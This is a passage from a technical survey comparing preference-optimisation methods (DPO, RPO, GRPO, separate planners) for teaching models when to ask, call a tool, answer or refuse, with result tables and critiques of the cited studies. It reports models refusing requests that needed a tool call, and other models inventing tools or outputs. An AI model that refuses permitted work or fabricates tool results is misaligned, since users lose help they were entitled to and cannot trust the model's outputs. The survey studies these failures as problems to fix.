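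A conversation that starts with a clarifying question is naturally longer than one that starts with a direct answer, but a developer could extend the shorter one. If the model guesses 3,419 and the user objects that they meant loans, the model can answer again, so that both conversations have two responses. This also makes the comparison fairer, because it includes the extra turn needed to correct a bad guess. When the model guessed right, though, the user's second turn would be little more than thanks.

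*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) drops the assumption that every conversation has a score. Its algorithm learns from preferences between whole conversations and provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, roughly a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time, when there is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. This could help where users who mean different things give conflicting labels, which no single score can represent. But it is a reinforcement learning algorithm, not a loss for a fixed set of pairs.

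Among the methods that keep a DPO-style loss, SDPO and ACT have been tested on dialogue. DMPO and ETO have been tested on shopping tasks and text games, and Xiong and colleagues' loss has been tested on mathematics with tools. The shopping, game and mathematics tasks do not require the agent to find out what a person meant.

### Newer results on length

Later methods apply similar weights within a single response. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) gives tokens less weight the later they come. *MuSC* (2025), which trains models to follow complex instructions, uses a version of DPO in which every token can have its own weight:

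L = −log σ( β Σ_t w_t^w log[ π_θ / π_ref ]_t^w − β Σ_t w_t^l log[ π_θ / π_ref ]_t^l )

Here w_t^w and w_t^l are the weights of token t in the winner and the loser. DMPO is a special case in which all tokens of a response share the weight φ(t, T) and the user's tokens have zero weight. Weights for individual tokens could also correct DMPO's bias towards long final answers.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning. In *Outcome-Mass Alignment*, Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues (2026) studied training in which an agent attempts a task several times and learns from how the attempts compare. In one ALFWorld task they describe, a successful attempt took 14 turns and 1,663 tokens, while a failed one took 50 turns and 6,446 tokens. When every token counts equally, the failure receives 79.5% of the weight. If the software also counts the outcome once per turn, the failure makes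 up 78.1% of the outcomes, even though only one of the two attempts failed.

The correction counts each outcome once and gives each attempt the same total weight. The table shows success rates at the end of training for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Task and model | Uncorrected | Outcomes counted once | Equal total weight | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 73.4% | 38.3% | 76.6% | 82.8% |
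| ALFWorld, 3B | 74.2% | 61.7% | 77.3% | 81.2% |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 65.6% | 58.6% | 52.3% | 70.3% |
| WebShop, 3B | 64.8% | – | – | 57.0% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to which attempts run long. In ALFWorld, failed attempts often reach the 50-turn limit, so giving long attempts extra weight favours failures. In WebShop, successes and failures have similar lengths, and the correction helped one model and hurt the other. The main comparisons use one random seed, and the large drop from correcting only the counts of successes and failures shows that training is sensitive to such changes.

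Conversations with a clarifying question may well fail more often than direct answers, because a model that asks at the right times will ask about the harder requests. If they did, longer conversations would make up a disproportionate share of the losing trajectories, and a loss that adds up every token would most heavily penalise trajectories that begin with a question. Giving every trajectory the same total weight would reduce this effect, but it would also halve the weight of the question relative to the guess, as in the last row of the table of weights.

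A developer can avoid the choice by splitting the conversation into two ordinary pairs. One compares the question with the guess, labelled by how the simulated conversations turned out. The other compares two answers given after the same user reply. The responses in each pair share a prompt, so the normalising term cancels exactly, and the model is not trained to produce the user's words. *CollabLLM* builds its pairs this way, one turn at a time. This method requires more simulation, because judging the question properly means averaging over several possible replies.

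## Training the choice of action separately from its execution

Splitting a conversation into two pairs separates the first response from the final answer. But the first response involves two choices, what to do and how to word it. A single label covers both, which is a problem when a response gets one right and the other wrong.

Suppose the user may want the average of the two receivables, so the developer would like the model to ask. The two-figure answer is then the wrong action carried out well, and the poor question, "Could you give me more details?", is the right action carried out badly. If these two responses form a pair, either label teaches the model something unwanted:

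| Preferred response | Lesson about the action | Lesson about the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Two-figure answer | Answer instead of asking (wrong) | Name both kinds of receivable (right) |
| Poor question | Ask (right) | Ask vaguely (wrong) |

The DPO loss depends only on the sum of the action bracket and the wording bracket, so no label for this pair can reward both the better action and the better wording. A developer could drop such pairs, but would first have to identify them.

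Preference labels may often favour the response that is executed less well. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) applies DPO to pairs of emotional support responses, training strategy and wording together. People who compared the winners with the losers judged the winner's strategy better in 61% of cases and the loser's in 15%. They judged the winner more empathetic in 46% and the loser in 33%, so the label favoured the less empathetic response in a third of the comparisons.

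### Continuous-Utility DPO

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, try to avoid this conflict by training in two phases, one for choosing a strategy and one for carrying it out. They work mainly on mathematics, where a strategy might be to calculate directly or to reason backwards from the goal. The procedure is:

1. For each of 450 problems, eight prompts ask for eight different strategies. The model writes one solution per prompt, 3,600 in all.
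2. A judge model, Qwen 2.5 7B, scores each solution for correctness, efficiency and coherence, and combines these into a number from 0 to 1. A sound solution with one arithmetic slip might get 0.5, and a hopeless one 0.2.
3. The model tries to repair solutions that score below 0.4 without changing their strategy. Repairs that raise the score join the dataset.
4. Phase 1 pairs the highest-scoring strategy with each of the seven others, which gives 3,150 pairs.
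5. Phase 2 continues from the resulting model with 2,680 pairs, which are meant to compare two executions of the same strategy.

The pairs contain the plain problem without the strategy prompts. Both responses therefore share a prompt, and the normalising term cancels.

Phase 1 raised the share of problems on which the base models picked the best strategy from 35–46% to 68–78%. After both phases, accuracy on held-out problems was 5.3 to 6.6 points higher than before training for each of seven models on each of three test sets. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1 8B, including those for Step-DPO, a variant that compares individual reasoning steps.

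| Training | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 42.1% | 38.5% |
| DPO with right-or-wrong labels | 65.3% | 43.2% | 39.4% |
| Step-DPO | 66.8% | 44.3% | 40.1% |
| Phase 1 only | 66.1% | 43.7% | 37.8% |
| Both phases | 69.8% | 48.7% | 44.2% |

The method also worked outside mathematics. With four coding strategies, it raised the same model's score on the programming benchmark HumanEval from 74.3% to 79.2%, compared with 76.1% for DPO with right-or-wrong labels. With six strategies for causal reasoning, it raised accuracy from 78.4% to 83.3%, compared with 80.1% for DPO with those labels.

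Mohsin and colleagues print the ordinary DPO loss, which doesn't include the graded scores, despite the method's name. The scores only determine which solutions form pairs and which one wins. The paper's proof that DPO's implicit rewards will match the scores up to a constant requires a response that scores ΔU higher to win with probability σ(ΔU), but in their dataset the higher-scoring response always wins. With such labels, the loss keeps falling as the margin between the implicit rewards grows, so the theorem doesn't apply.

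### What each phase contributes

The most direct test of whether separating the phases helps would be to train on the same pairs in a single phase. Mohsin and colleagues mention that conflicting signals were a problem in an initial single-phase version, but they give no scores for it. The comparison with right-or-wrong labels changes the labels as well as the phases, so it doesn't isolate the effect of separating the phases.

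Phase 1 alone raised average accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.9 points, and it lowered accuracy in 6 of the 21 combinations of model and test set. So models became much better at picking the judge's preferred strategy but hardly better at solving problems. Mohsin and colleagues argue that strategy selection is the main bottleneck, because the full method beats Step-DPO. But phase 1 alone has a lower average than Step-DPO for all seven models, which suggests that strategy selection isn't the main bottleneck.

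Another ablation gives each model the best strategy in advance, so that only execution matters. On DeepMath, the fully trained DeepSeek model averaged 65.8% over four strategies, while the original model averaged 61.0%. This 4.8-point gain is close to the 5.6-point gain in the table above, so most of the improvement probably comes from better execution. It is hard to say whether phase 1 was needed without a run of phase 2 alone.

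At most 26% of the 2,680 phase 2 pairs can hold the strategy fixed, although the paper describes all of them as doing so. By the paper's own count, 1,989 of the pairs compare two original solutions. Each problem has only one original solution per strategy, so these pairs must compare different strategies. The most frequent combinations in phase 2 confirm this, and they include numerical methods against step-by-step reasoning. Phase 2 was therefore mostly further training on pairs that mix strategies, and its success is weak evidence for separating choice from execution.

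Phase 1 has the same weakness by design. To say that one strategy is better than another for a given model, one would need the average score over all the ways the model might carry it out:

U(a, x) = Σ_y P(y | a, x) U(x, y)

where a is the strategy and the sum runs over solutions that use it. Mohsin and colleagues estimate this average from one solution. If the model picks the right approach and then slips in the arithmetic, the right approach loses, which is the conflict that the two phases were supposed to remove.

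Their check on the judge doesn't rule this out. On DeepMath, the solutions with the judge's preferred strategy were correct 69% of the time and the others 51%. But picking the highest-scoring of eight attempts would favour correct ones even if all eight used the same strategy. Sampling several solutions per strategy and comparing the averages would be a better test, but it would take several times as much compute.

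Noise in the scores makes the labels even less reliable. When the judge scored the same solutions five times, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.087, while the median gap between winner and loser in phase 1 was only 0.136. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the judge would reverse a real gap of that size about 13% of the time, and half of the recorded gaps are smaller. Other judge models largely agreed with Qwen on the ranking, so the problem is not limited to one judge.

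The paper's formal argument for two phases instead concerns pairs that push the same strategy's probability in opposite directions. If strategy A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, then the pair of A and B lowers B's probability, and the pair of B and C raises it. Mohsin and colleagues call this a conflict, but both labels fit a single order, which Bradley-Terry scores can represent. Pairs without the best strategy may waste training, but they don't contradict the others.

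### Applying the two phases to ambiguous requests

In mathematics, all eight strategies are meant to reach the same answer, and a judge can read the finished solution. For phase 1 to work on ambiguous requests, a clarifying question would instead have to be scored by simulating conversations, averaging over different users and several wordings of the question, and applying a penalty for the extra turn.

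For phase 2, the developer would need several questions and several answers for each request, and a reliable way to tell them apart, which is easy if asking and answering are the only actions. Phase 2 could still undo phase 1, because training on pairs of questions might make a model ask less, just as training on pairs of refusals made Razin and colleagues' models refuse less. After each phase, the developer would have to measure how often the model asks a question.

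The order of the phases matters too. Suppose the model's questions are so vague that asking leads to the right answer only half the time, while guessing succeeds 60% of the time. If the choice of action is trained first, the model will correctly learn to guess. But if the second phase then improves its questions until asking succeeds 90% of the time, guessing is no longer the better choice. It seems safer to train execution first, or to repeat the choice phase afterwards.

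The closest test in dialogue is *DecoupledESC* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which covers emotional support conversations. The actions are eight strategies, such as asking questions, reflecting feelings and giving suggestions. The researchers trained one model to name a strategy, using 21,370 pairs of strategy names with no response text. They trained another to write the response, using 11,887 pairs of responses to the same conversation under the same strategy. This separates action from wording much more cleanly than Continuous-Utility DPO does, because the action and wording brackets belong to different models.

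The table compares this approach with a single model that both names the strategy and writes the response. Bias measures how far a model overuses some strategies, so lower is better. Macro F1 measures agreement with the strategy a human supporter used.

| Training | Bias, Qwen2.5 7B | Bias, Llama 3.1 8B | Macro F1, Qwen | Macro F1, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, SFT | 0.31 | 0.26 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
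| One model, then DPO | 0.30 | 0.28 | 19.0 | 19.9 |
| Two models, SFT | 0.27 | 0.23 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Two models, then DPO | 0.22 | 0.15 | 21.8 | 22.9 |

DPO slightly worsened the single model's choice of strategy but improved the separate planner's, as one would expect if mixed pairs give conflicting signals. The comparison is imperfect because the two systems were necessarily trained on different pairs. The gains in F1 are also small, and agreement with the human supporter remains low, though several strategies may suit the same moment.

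The effect on the responses is less clear. Three psychologists preferred the two-model Llama system to the single model on fluency, professionalism, empathy and helpfulness, but GPT-4.1 mini gave it a lower helpfulness score, 2.17 against 2.28 out of 5. Length may have influenced the writer's training, since winning responses averaged 125 characters and losing ones 84.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to demonstrate the conflict directly. They trained some single models on pairs whose loser had both a worse strategy and a worse response, and others on pairs whose loser had only a worse response. The first group chose strategies better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the second kind of pair harms the choice of strategy. But those pairs may instead provide little information about the choice, because when both responses name the same strategy, its name cancels in the loss. Neither dataset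 contains pairs that actually conflict, in which one response has the better strategy and the other carries out its strategy better.

### Planners that choose and models that write

Separate planners predate these uses of DPO. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called PPDPP, in which a small language model, RoBERTa, reads the conversation and picks one of 5 to 11 actions. The system then adds the written instruction for that action to the prompt of a much larger model, such as ChatGPT, which writes the response. The larger model's parameters never change.

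The planner first learns to imitate the actions people took in recorded dialogues. It then trains by reinforcement learning on simulated conversations, in which one copy of ChatGPT writes the assistant's responses, another plays the user and a third judges progress. The table shows how often the conversations reached their goal.

| | Emotional support | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT without a planner | 77% | 69% |
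| Planner that imitates people | 73% | 80% |
| Planner after imitation and reinforcement learning | 85% | 84% |

In emotional support, a planner trained to imitate people's choices did worse than no planner. A strategy that suits a human supporter may not suit ChatGPT, and the planner can learn how well the writer carries out each action only from the simulated conversations. The planner that Zhang, Knox and Choi compared with their joint model lacked this information, because it predicted only whether a request was ambiguous.

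*Planning Like Human* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced DPDP, which adds a slower planner for difficult moments. DPDP also starts with RoBERTa, but if the probabilities of its two most likely actions differ by less than a set threshold, it simulates several continuations of the conversation before choosing. Raising the threshold makes it simulate more often. Its planner learns by reinforcement learning, first from scored recordings and then from simulated conversations, although DPDP is sometimes grouped with preference-based methods. Of these planners, only the one in *DecoupledESC* learned from preference pairs.

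The fast planner alone reached the goal in 90% of emotional support conversations, and adding simulation at every decision raised this to 99%. These figures are hard to believe, because the conversations with simulation ended after 2.1 turns on average. He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody resolves a patient's problem that quickly, and that the judge model often marked conversations as successful too early. The same model supplied the rewards in training. Simulation also required up to 30 calls to a language model per decision instead of 3. In price negotiations, simulation produced more deals but worse ones for the buyer.

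Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, apply the idea to clarifying questions. A simulated shopper refers to "that jacket" when several are in view, and the assistant can ask about the brand, price or position before naming one. The assistant scores 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and −0.1 for each question. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate ideal play, then froze it. At every turn, the frozen model writes both a question and an answer, and a small trained chooser, called BACE, scores the two and sends the better one.

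Their practical reason for this design is that if one model both decides and writes, correcting a bad decision also changes the parameters that produce the wording. Their results fit this. The table shows how often each system asked exactly the right number of questions and then named the right object.

| Training after fine-tuning | Two questions needed | Three or more needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 48% |
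| Reinforcement learning on the whole model (GRPO) | 66% | 25% |
| A trained chooser, with the writer also in training (ArCHer) | 62% | 20% |
| A trained chooser, with the writer frozen (BACE) | 85% | 56% |

Freezing the writer probably helped, but BACE also kept track of which objects were still possible, which the other systems had to infer. Over 99% of its decisions followed the simple rule of asking a question while more than one object remained. The rule worked because the system received a list of candidates, which real requests don't include, and the simulated shopper always answered accurately. Even on this task, BACE's average reward of 0.940 was barely above the 0.938 of the fine-tuned model it started from.

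### Inherited mistakes and adjustable choices

When a planner chooses the wrong action, the model that writes the response may have no way to correct it. In *PassiveQA* (2026), a planner decides whether to ask or answer, and the answering model's prompt leaves that decision out. The stated aim is to reduce the pressure to invent facts. But if the planner wrongly sends the question about receivables to this model, the model will probably guess. An unnecessary instruction to ask is just as much of a problem, because the writing model then has to find something to ask about.

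BACE avoids some of this because its chooser reads the actual question and answer before picking one, so it can choose a good answer over a vague question. However, BACE has to write two responses at every turn and discard one. A planner that has learned which actions suit a particular writer may also need retraining when the developer replaces that writer with a newer model.

In return, the developer can see the choice and change it. Suppose the planner estimates a probability p that the likeliest reading is correct, asking leads to the right answer with probability q, and a question costs the user c. The system should ask when

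q − c > p

For the receivables, p is 0.6 and q is 0.9, so the system asks as long as c is below 0.3. If users complain about too many questions, the developer can raise c to 0.35 and the system will answer instead, with no new training. To make the same change in a model trained by DPO on questions and answers, the developer would normally have to relabel the pairs and train again. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) describes a system with a similar control, which answers directly once its confidence in the leading candidate reaches a set threshold. This kind of control depends on accurate probabilities, though, and a planner that is overconfident about one reading will still guess too often.

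*DialogXpert* (2025) describes LDPP, a successor to PPDPP that learns its own compact set of actions instead of using a list written by experts. Experts no longer have to define the actions, but the learned actions have no names that a developer could check.

A single model could keep some of the same control by writing a short action label, such as "ask" or "answer", before each response. The developer could train the choice on pairs of labels alone, and the wording on pairs of responses that start with the same label. A shared label has the same probability in both responses, so it cancels in the loss. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) uses this approach for wording. Its model's reasoning occasionally included the right style plan, but the output didn't follow it. Both responses in each training pair therefore share the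 winner's reasoning, so that DPO targets the final output. Training on wording could still shift the choice of label, because both depend on the same parameters. The developer could easily detect this by checking the probability of one short label, instead of adding up the probabilities of thousands of possible questions.

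## Pairs over tool calls, questions and abstention

Most of the experiments so far give the model two actions, asking and answering. An assistant with tools can call a tool (a program, such as a database search, that the model runs by writing its name and inputs), ask for a missing detail, answer from memory, or say that it can't help. Usually only one of these four actions is right, but a preference pair can include only one of the three wrong ones.

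### One request, four actions

Suppose the assistant no longer has the table of receivables, but has a tool that looks up receivables by category and region. The user asks for the recorded investment for the Americas without naming a category, so the assistant should ask. Small changes to the situation would make each of the other actions right:

| Situation | Call the tool | Ask | Answer without a tool | Say it can't help |
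|---|---|---|---|---|
| The category is missing | Guesses the category | Right | Makes up a figure | Gives up too early |
| The user names the category | Right | Needless question | Makes up a figure | Needless refusal |
| The only tool converts currencies | Misuses the tool | Pointless question | Makes up a figure | Right |
| The figure is already in the conversation | Needless call | Needless question | Right | Needless refusal |

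Pairing the right action in each row with each of the three wrong ones gives twelve kinds of pair. A developer who builds only one kind can't assume the model will learn the other eleven.

The choice of loser also affects how fast the model improves. Suppose that when the category is missing, the model guesses it 60% of the time, asks for it 20%, makes up a figure 15% and refuses 5%. Suppose also that each action has an adjustable score, as in the earlier example of good and poor questions, and that training raises the question's score by 1 and lowers the loser's by 1.

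| Loser paired with the question | Guesses the category | Asks | Makes up a figure | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Call with a guessed category | 23% | 56% | 16% | 5% |
| Made-up figure | 48% | 44% | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal | 46% | 41% | 11% | 1% |

Pairing the question with the model's most common mistake works best, though the model then makes up figures slightly more often. So it helps to know which mistakes a model makes before building the pairs.

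### When2Call

Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) built a test and a training set, *When2Call*, around these four actions. They started from existing requests with known tool calls and kept those that nobody could answer without a tool. They then used a language model, Mixtral 8x22B, to help turn each request into up to three versions. The first is the original request, which needs the tool. The second leaves out a required input, so the assistant should ask for it. The third is a related request that the tool can't handle, so the assistant should say so. Mixtral also wrote the other responses to each version.

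Answering from memory is always wrong in this data. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the data covers only one kind of tool use, since an assistant can often do simple arithmetic, for example, without a calculator.

In each pair, the correct response is preferred, and the rejected response is drawn at random from the other actions. The correct action is calling a tool for 4,500 requests, asking a question for 3,000 and refusing for 3,000. This mix is meant to keep the model from becoming too cautious. Ross and colleagues combined these pairs one to one with a second set, in which a correct tool call is preferred to a corrupted one with missing inputs, wrong values or too few calls. In about half the data, therefore, both responses take the same action.

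The loss is reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), which is related to DPO. With one label per pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin m grows, while RPO pulls m towards a target gap g. In the version that *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes to the original method, the loss is the KL divergence between Bernoulli distributions with probabilities σ(g) and σ(m). It is lowest when m equals g, and it becomes the DPO loss as g goes to infinity. Ross and colleagues describe which response wins but not how large the target gap is, so it is hard to say how far their training departs from DPO.

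They trained two sizes of Mistral-NeMo-Minitron with SFT on public tool-calling data. They then compared two ways of using When2Call, either adding its examples to the SFT data or running RPO on its pairs after SFT. The last two columns below come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use.

| Model and training | Right action on When2Call | Picks a call when it has no tools | BFCL, correct calls | BFCL, no call when no tool fits |
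|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, baseline SFT | 47.8% | 16% | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B, SFT with When2Call | 67.8% | 4.3% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4B, RPO | 69.1% | 1.9% | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B, baseline SFT | 49.1% | 19% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B, SFT with When2Call | 68.2% | 7.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8B, RPO | 70.0% | 1.2% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

RPO does better than SFT in every column. On BFCL, adding the When2Call examples to SFT reduced the share of correct calls, while RPO reduced it less with the smaller model and not at all with the larger. Ross and colleagues conclude that RPO balances the incentive to call tools against the incentive not to.

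Their breakdown by action for the 8B model is less reassuring. It shows how often each version chose correctly:

| Right action | Baseline SFT | SFT with When2Call | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the tool | 97% | 88% | 77% |
| Ask | 27% | 71% | 64% |
| Say it can't help | 17% | 40% | 66% |

The RPO model failed to choose a needed call in 23% of cases, twice as often as the SFT model. Of the 1,295 requests where it should have called a tool, it refused 138. The baseline refused 7 and the SFT model 9.

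The two tests may give different results because they measure different things. To make a correct call on BFCL, a model must both decide to call and write the call properly, and the pairs with damaged calls could have improved the writing enough to hide a growing tendency not to call. When2Call compares the model's probabilities for four prewritten responses, so a model that has learned Mixtral's way of refusing may assign a higher probability to refusals worded that way. In a smaller test where GPT-4 Turbo classified what the models wrote, RPO's lead over SFT was larger, but the results aren't broken down by action, so they don't show whether the tendency not to call remained.

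The damaged calls could have caused some of the reluctance. Razin and colleagues found that training on very similar pairs tends to make the preferred response less likely along with the rejected one, and a correct call is nearly identical to a copy with one wrong value. Nobody has tested this here. Comparing a model trained with those pairs to one trained without them would show whether they contribute.

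The missed calls matter more when more requests need a call. Only 35% of the When2Call test requests do. The baseline would choose correctly more often than the RPO model if more than about two thirds of requests needed a call and the rest were split evenly between asking and refusing. But accuracy doesn't measure harm, and an unwanted call that books the wrong flight does more harm than a needless question.

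Choosing losers at random also used many pairs on rare mistakes. Answers from memory made up about a third of the losers in the first set, but only 11% of the baseline 8B model's mistakes. Unwanted calls made up 68% of its mistakes. Other models need different pairs. Llama 3.1 70B chose a tool call for 95% of the requests where it should have asked a question. Qwen 2.5 72B chose to ask a question 46% of the time when no tool could help. Ross and colleagues suggest adjusting the pairs to the mistakes a model makes.

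### DiaTool-DPO

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DiaTool-DPO*, pair whole conversations instead of single responses. They took recorded tool-use conversations and had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite some so that the user left out details and the assistant had to ask. They also removed the needed tool from some conversations, so that the assistant had to refuse. Matching each request with conversations that suit a different situation gave 16,794 pairs:

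| Request | Winner | Loser | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Calls at once | Asks first | 5,181 |
| Complete | Calls at once | Refuses | 2,652 |
| Details missing | Asks for all of them, then calls | Calls at once | 2,651 |
| Details missing | Asks for all of them, then calls | Asks for only some, then calls | 2,530 |
| Details missing | Asks for all of them, then calls | Refuses | 2,651 |
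| No suitable tool | Refuses | Calls a tool, sometimes after asking | 1,129 |

Each action is preferred in some pairs and rejected in others. The fourth row covers a mistake that single-response pairs don't include, in which the assistant starts by asking but then invents the remaining details.

The loss adapts DMPO, the trajectory loss described earlier, so that the weights in each conversation add up to 1. It also requires the winning conversation to lead by a set margin and masks the user's words. Jung and colleagues used it to train Llama 3 8B in Korean after SFT on tool use, and tested the model on FunctionChat-Bench, a Korean benchmark. As a control, they continued SFT on the same model using only the winning conversations.

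| Training | Correct call | Asks for missing details | Refuses when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.843 | 0.639 | 0.826 |
| More SFT on the winners | 0.457 | 0.806 | 0.913 |
| DPO without the changes to the loss | 0.857 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| DiaTool-DPO | 0.857 | 0.917 | 0.913 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 0.914 | 0.972 | 1.000 |

The second row is the most informative. SFT on the winners taught the model to ask and refuse, but correct calls fell by almost half. This is surprising, because about half the winners call a tool at once. DPO on the same winners, paired with the losers, taught the model to ask just as well without reducing its correct calls. Jung and colleagues suggest that SFT doesn't show the model the difference between situations that need a question and those that need a call, which seems plausible.

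In one English example from the DiaTool-DPO paper, a user wants to convert dollars to euros without giving an amount. The SFT model called the converter with 1,000 dollars, while the model trained with DiaTool-DPO asked how much to convert.

The refusal scores are much weaker evidence. They are consistent with a test of only 23 requests that should be refused, which would make the rise from 0.826 to 0.913 a difference of two requests. With Jung and colleagues' own 8B model, DiaTool-DPO lowered the score from 0.913 to 0.826, which would also be two requests. Jung and colleagues attribute the fall to the small number of pairs in which refusal is preferred, but with one training run and so few requests, it could easily be chance. The gain in asking is less likely to be chance, since it amounts to about ten requests out of 36.

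### Invented tools in The Reasoning Trap

Both of these studies start from models trained with SFT. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried DPO on a model that was much more prone to inventing tools. They had trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning to reason before calling tools. It became better at tool tasks but far worse at recognising when it had no suitable tool.

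The test has 296 requests where the model has no tools and 296 where it has only an irrelevant one. A judge model, DeepSeek-R1, counts a response as a hallucination if it invents a tool, misuses the irrelevant one, or answers directly as if it had the information.

In the DPO pairs where the needed tool is missing, the preferred response is an admission that the model can't make the call, and the rejected response contains an invented tool and output. Yin and colleagues also included pairs in which the tool is available and correct use is preferred over refusal, to keep the model from becoming passive.

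| Model | Hallucinates with no tool | Hallucinates with an irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With an instruction to use only the tools provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| After DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO cut hallucinations substantially, whereas the instruction barely helped, but it also erased almost half of the gains from reinforcement learning on tool tasks. The DPO-trained model still hallucinated more than the original model.

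A crude alternative to DPO would be to send 38% of requests, chosen at random, to the model trained with reinforcement learning and the rest to the original. Hallucination rates would be about 56% and 72%, nearly the same as after DPO, and the average reward would be 0.31, only 0.03 less than with DPO.

One DPO result can't establish Yin and colleagues' conclusion that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes a model less useful. The reward also falls both when the model refuses a task it could do and when it tries and makes a bad tool call, so it doesn't show which happened. Counting refusals on tasks where the right tool is available would separate the two.

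### Learning to recognise the better action

A model can also learn from a pair of actions by judging it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, take recorded steps by an expert and sample one alternative for each from the untrained model. They discard alternatives identical to the expert's action. The model then sees the situation and both actions in random order, reasons about them, and picks one. (The method shares its initials with action-based contrastive self-training but is unrelated.)

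Choosing the expert's action earns a reward of 1. In two of the three environments, a different but valid action earns 0.1, and a badly formatted response loses 0.5. Training uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. This stage rewards the model for recognising the expert's action, whereas DPO would raise the probability of writing it. Afterwards, the model learns to produce actions by imitating the expert, and more reinforcement learning can follow.

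The tests are the household, shopping and science environments that appeared in the DMPO experiments. These results are for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | ALFWorld, success | WebShop, success | ScienceWorld, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 85.7% | 28.0% | 21.9 |
| Judging pairs, then imitation | 89.8% | 32.0% | 32.9 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 94.3% | 39.5% | 30.5 |
| The same, after DPO on the pairs | 93.6% | 41.4% | 33.6 |
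| The same, after judging the pairs | 96.2% | 42.8% | 34.6 |

Across the three environments, judging the pairs first added an average of 3.1 points to imitation and reinforcement learning, and DPO on the same pairs added 1.4. An extra round of ordinary reinforcement learning made the results worse, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. But the error bars come from repeated tests of each trained model and don't show how much the results would vary between training runs, so a difference of a point or two between DPO and judging could be due to chance.

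The method assumes that the expert's action is usually better than the model's. Liu and colleagues defend this assumption for their environments, where the recorded trajectories are successful and the model has had no training on the task. Even so, if two actions are equally good, the model loses reward for picking the one the expert didn't take. Before training, Qwen3-8B preferred the expert's action in only 45% of 400 held-out pairs, perhaps because it had generated the alternatives itself. Training raised this to 86.5%.

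The assumption that the recorded assistant took the better action is much less likely to hold for ordinary conversations. If the recorded assistant guesses, the model would learn to prefer guessing, as it would with action-based contrastive self-training.

### Asking and refusing too much

Training a model to ask or refuse can make it do so when it should act. The remedy, as in action-based contrastive self-training, is to have each action preferred in some pairs and rejected in others. The earlier formula for annotators who disagree gives the size of the effect when the pairs are uneven. Suppose the model ignores the content of the request and can only change its general tendency to ask. If asking is preferred to calling a tool in a share f of the pairs, the loss is lowest when training multiplies the odds of asking over calling by ( f / (1 − f) )^(1/β). With f at one half, the odds stay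 the same. If asking is preferred in 90% of pairs and β is 0.5, they rise about 80-fold on every request. A real model can read the request, but it may learn the general tendency first because it is simpler.

A smaller β makes the effect stronger, which may be relevant to a finding by Jung and colleagues. When they lowered β, the model overfitted to asking questions and refusing, and lost some of its ability to call tools. Raising the required margin also made its tool calls worse.

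Having equal numbers of pairs favouring each action isn't enough to prevent a bias towards one of them. In When2Call's first set of pairs, calling is preferred to refusing in about 1,500 pairs and refusing to calling in about 1,000, yet the RPO model refused many requests that needed a call. Side effects of training can outweigh the preference labels. Razin and colleagues used DPO on pairs meant to encourage refusal, and their models refused less.

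Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, sample several responses from the model at each step. They rank a correct call first, then asking or switching tools, then a call with an invented input or an unsuitable tool. Asking is therefore preferred when the other sample is a bad call and rejected when it is a correct one. Their measure of usefulness gives 20 points for a completed task, deducts 10 for a hallucination and up to 10 for unnecessary calls, and gives no points for a needless refusal.

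Training data in which the assistant always uses the tools it has can also make a model call them too often. *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B* (2026) describes a small model for Tajik whose SFT data contained no conversations in which the assistant had tools but answered without using one. After training, the model correctly made no call on 31.0% of English requests that no tool fitted, down from 62.1%. The developers think the drop was caused by a filter that removed such conversations, but they haven't yet retrained the model with them included.

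Training a model to avoid one mistake can make another more common. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on the When2Call data with GRPO. The rate at which the model invented tools fell from 41.5% to 5.7%, but the rate at which it wrongly answered directly rose from 17.1% to 24.8%. A test that counted only tool calls would have shown only the improvement.

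When2Call's breakdown by action is the most useful measure in these studies because it shows how often the model failed to act and what it did instead. Jung and colleagues' score for correct calls also reveals a bias toward one action, though it can't distinguish a needless question from a badly written call. Liu and colleagues' environments have no user to ask, so their results can't show whether the method makes a model ask too often.

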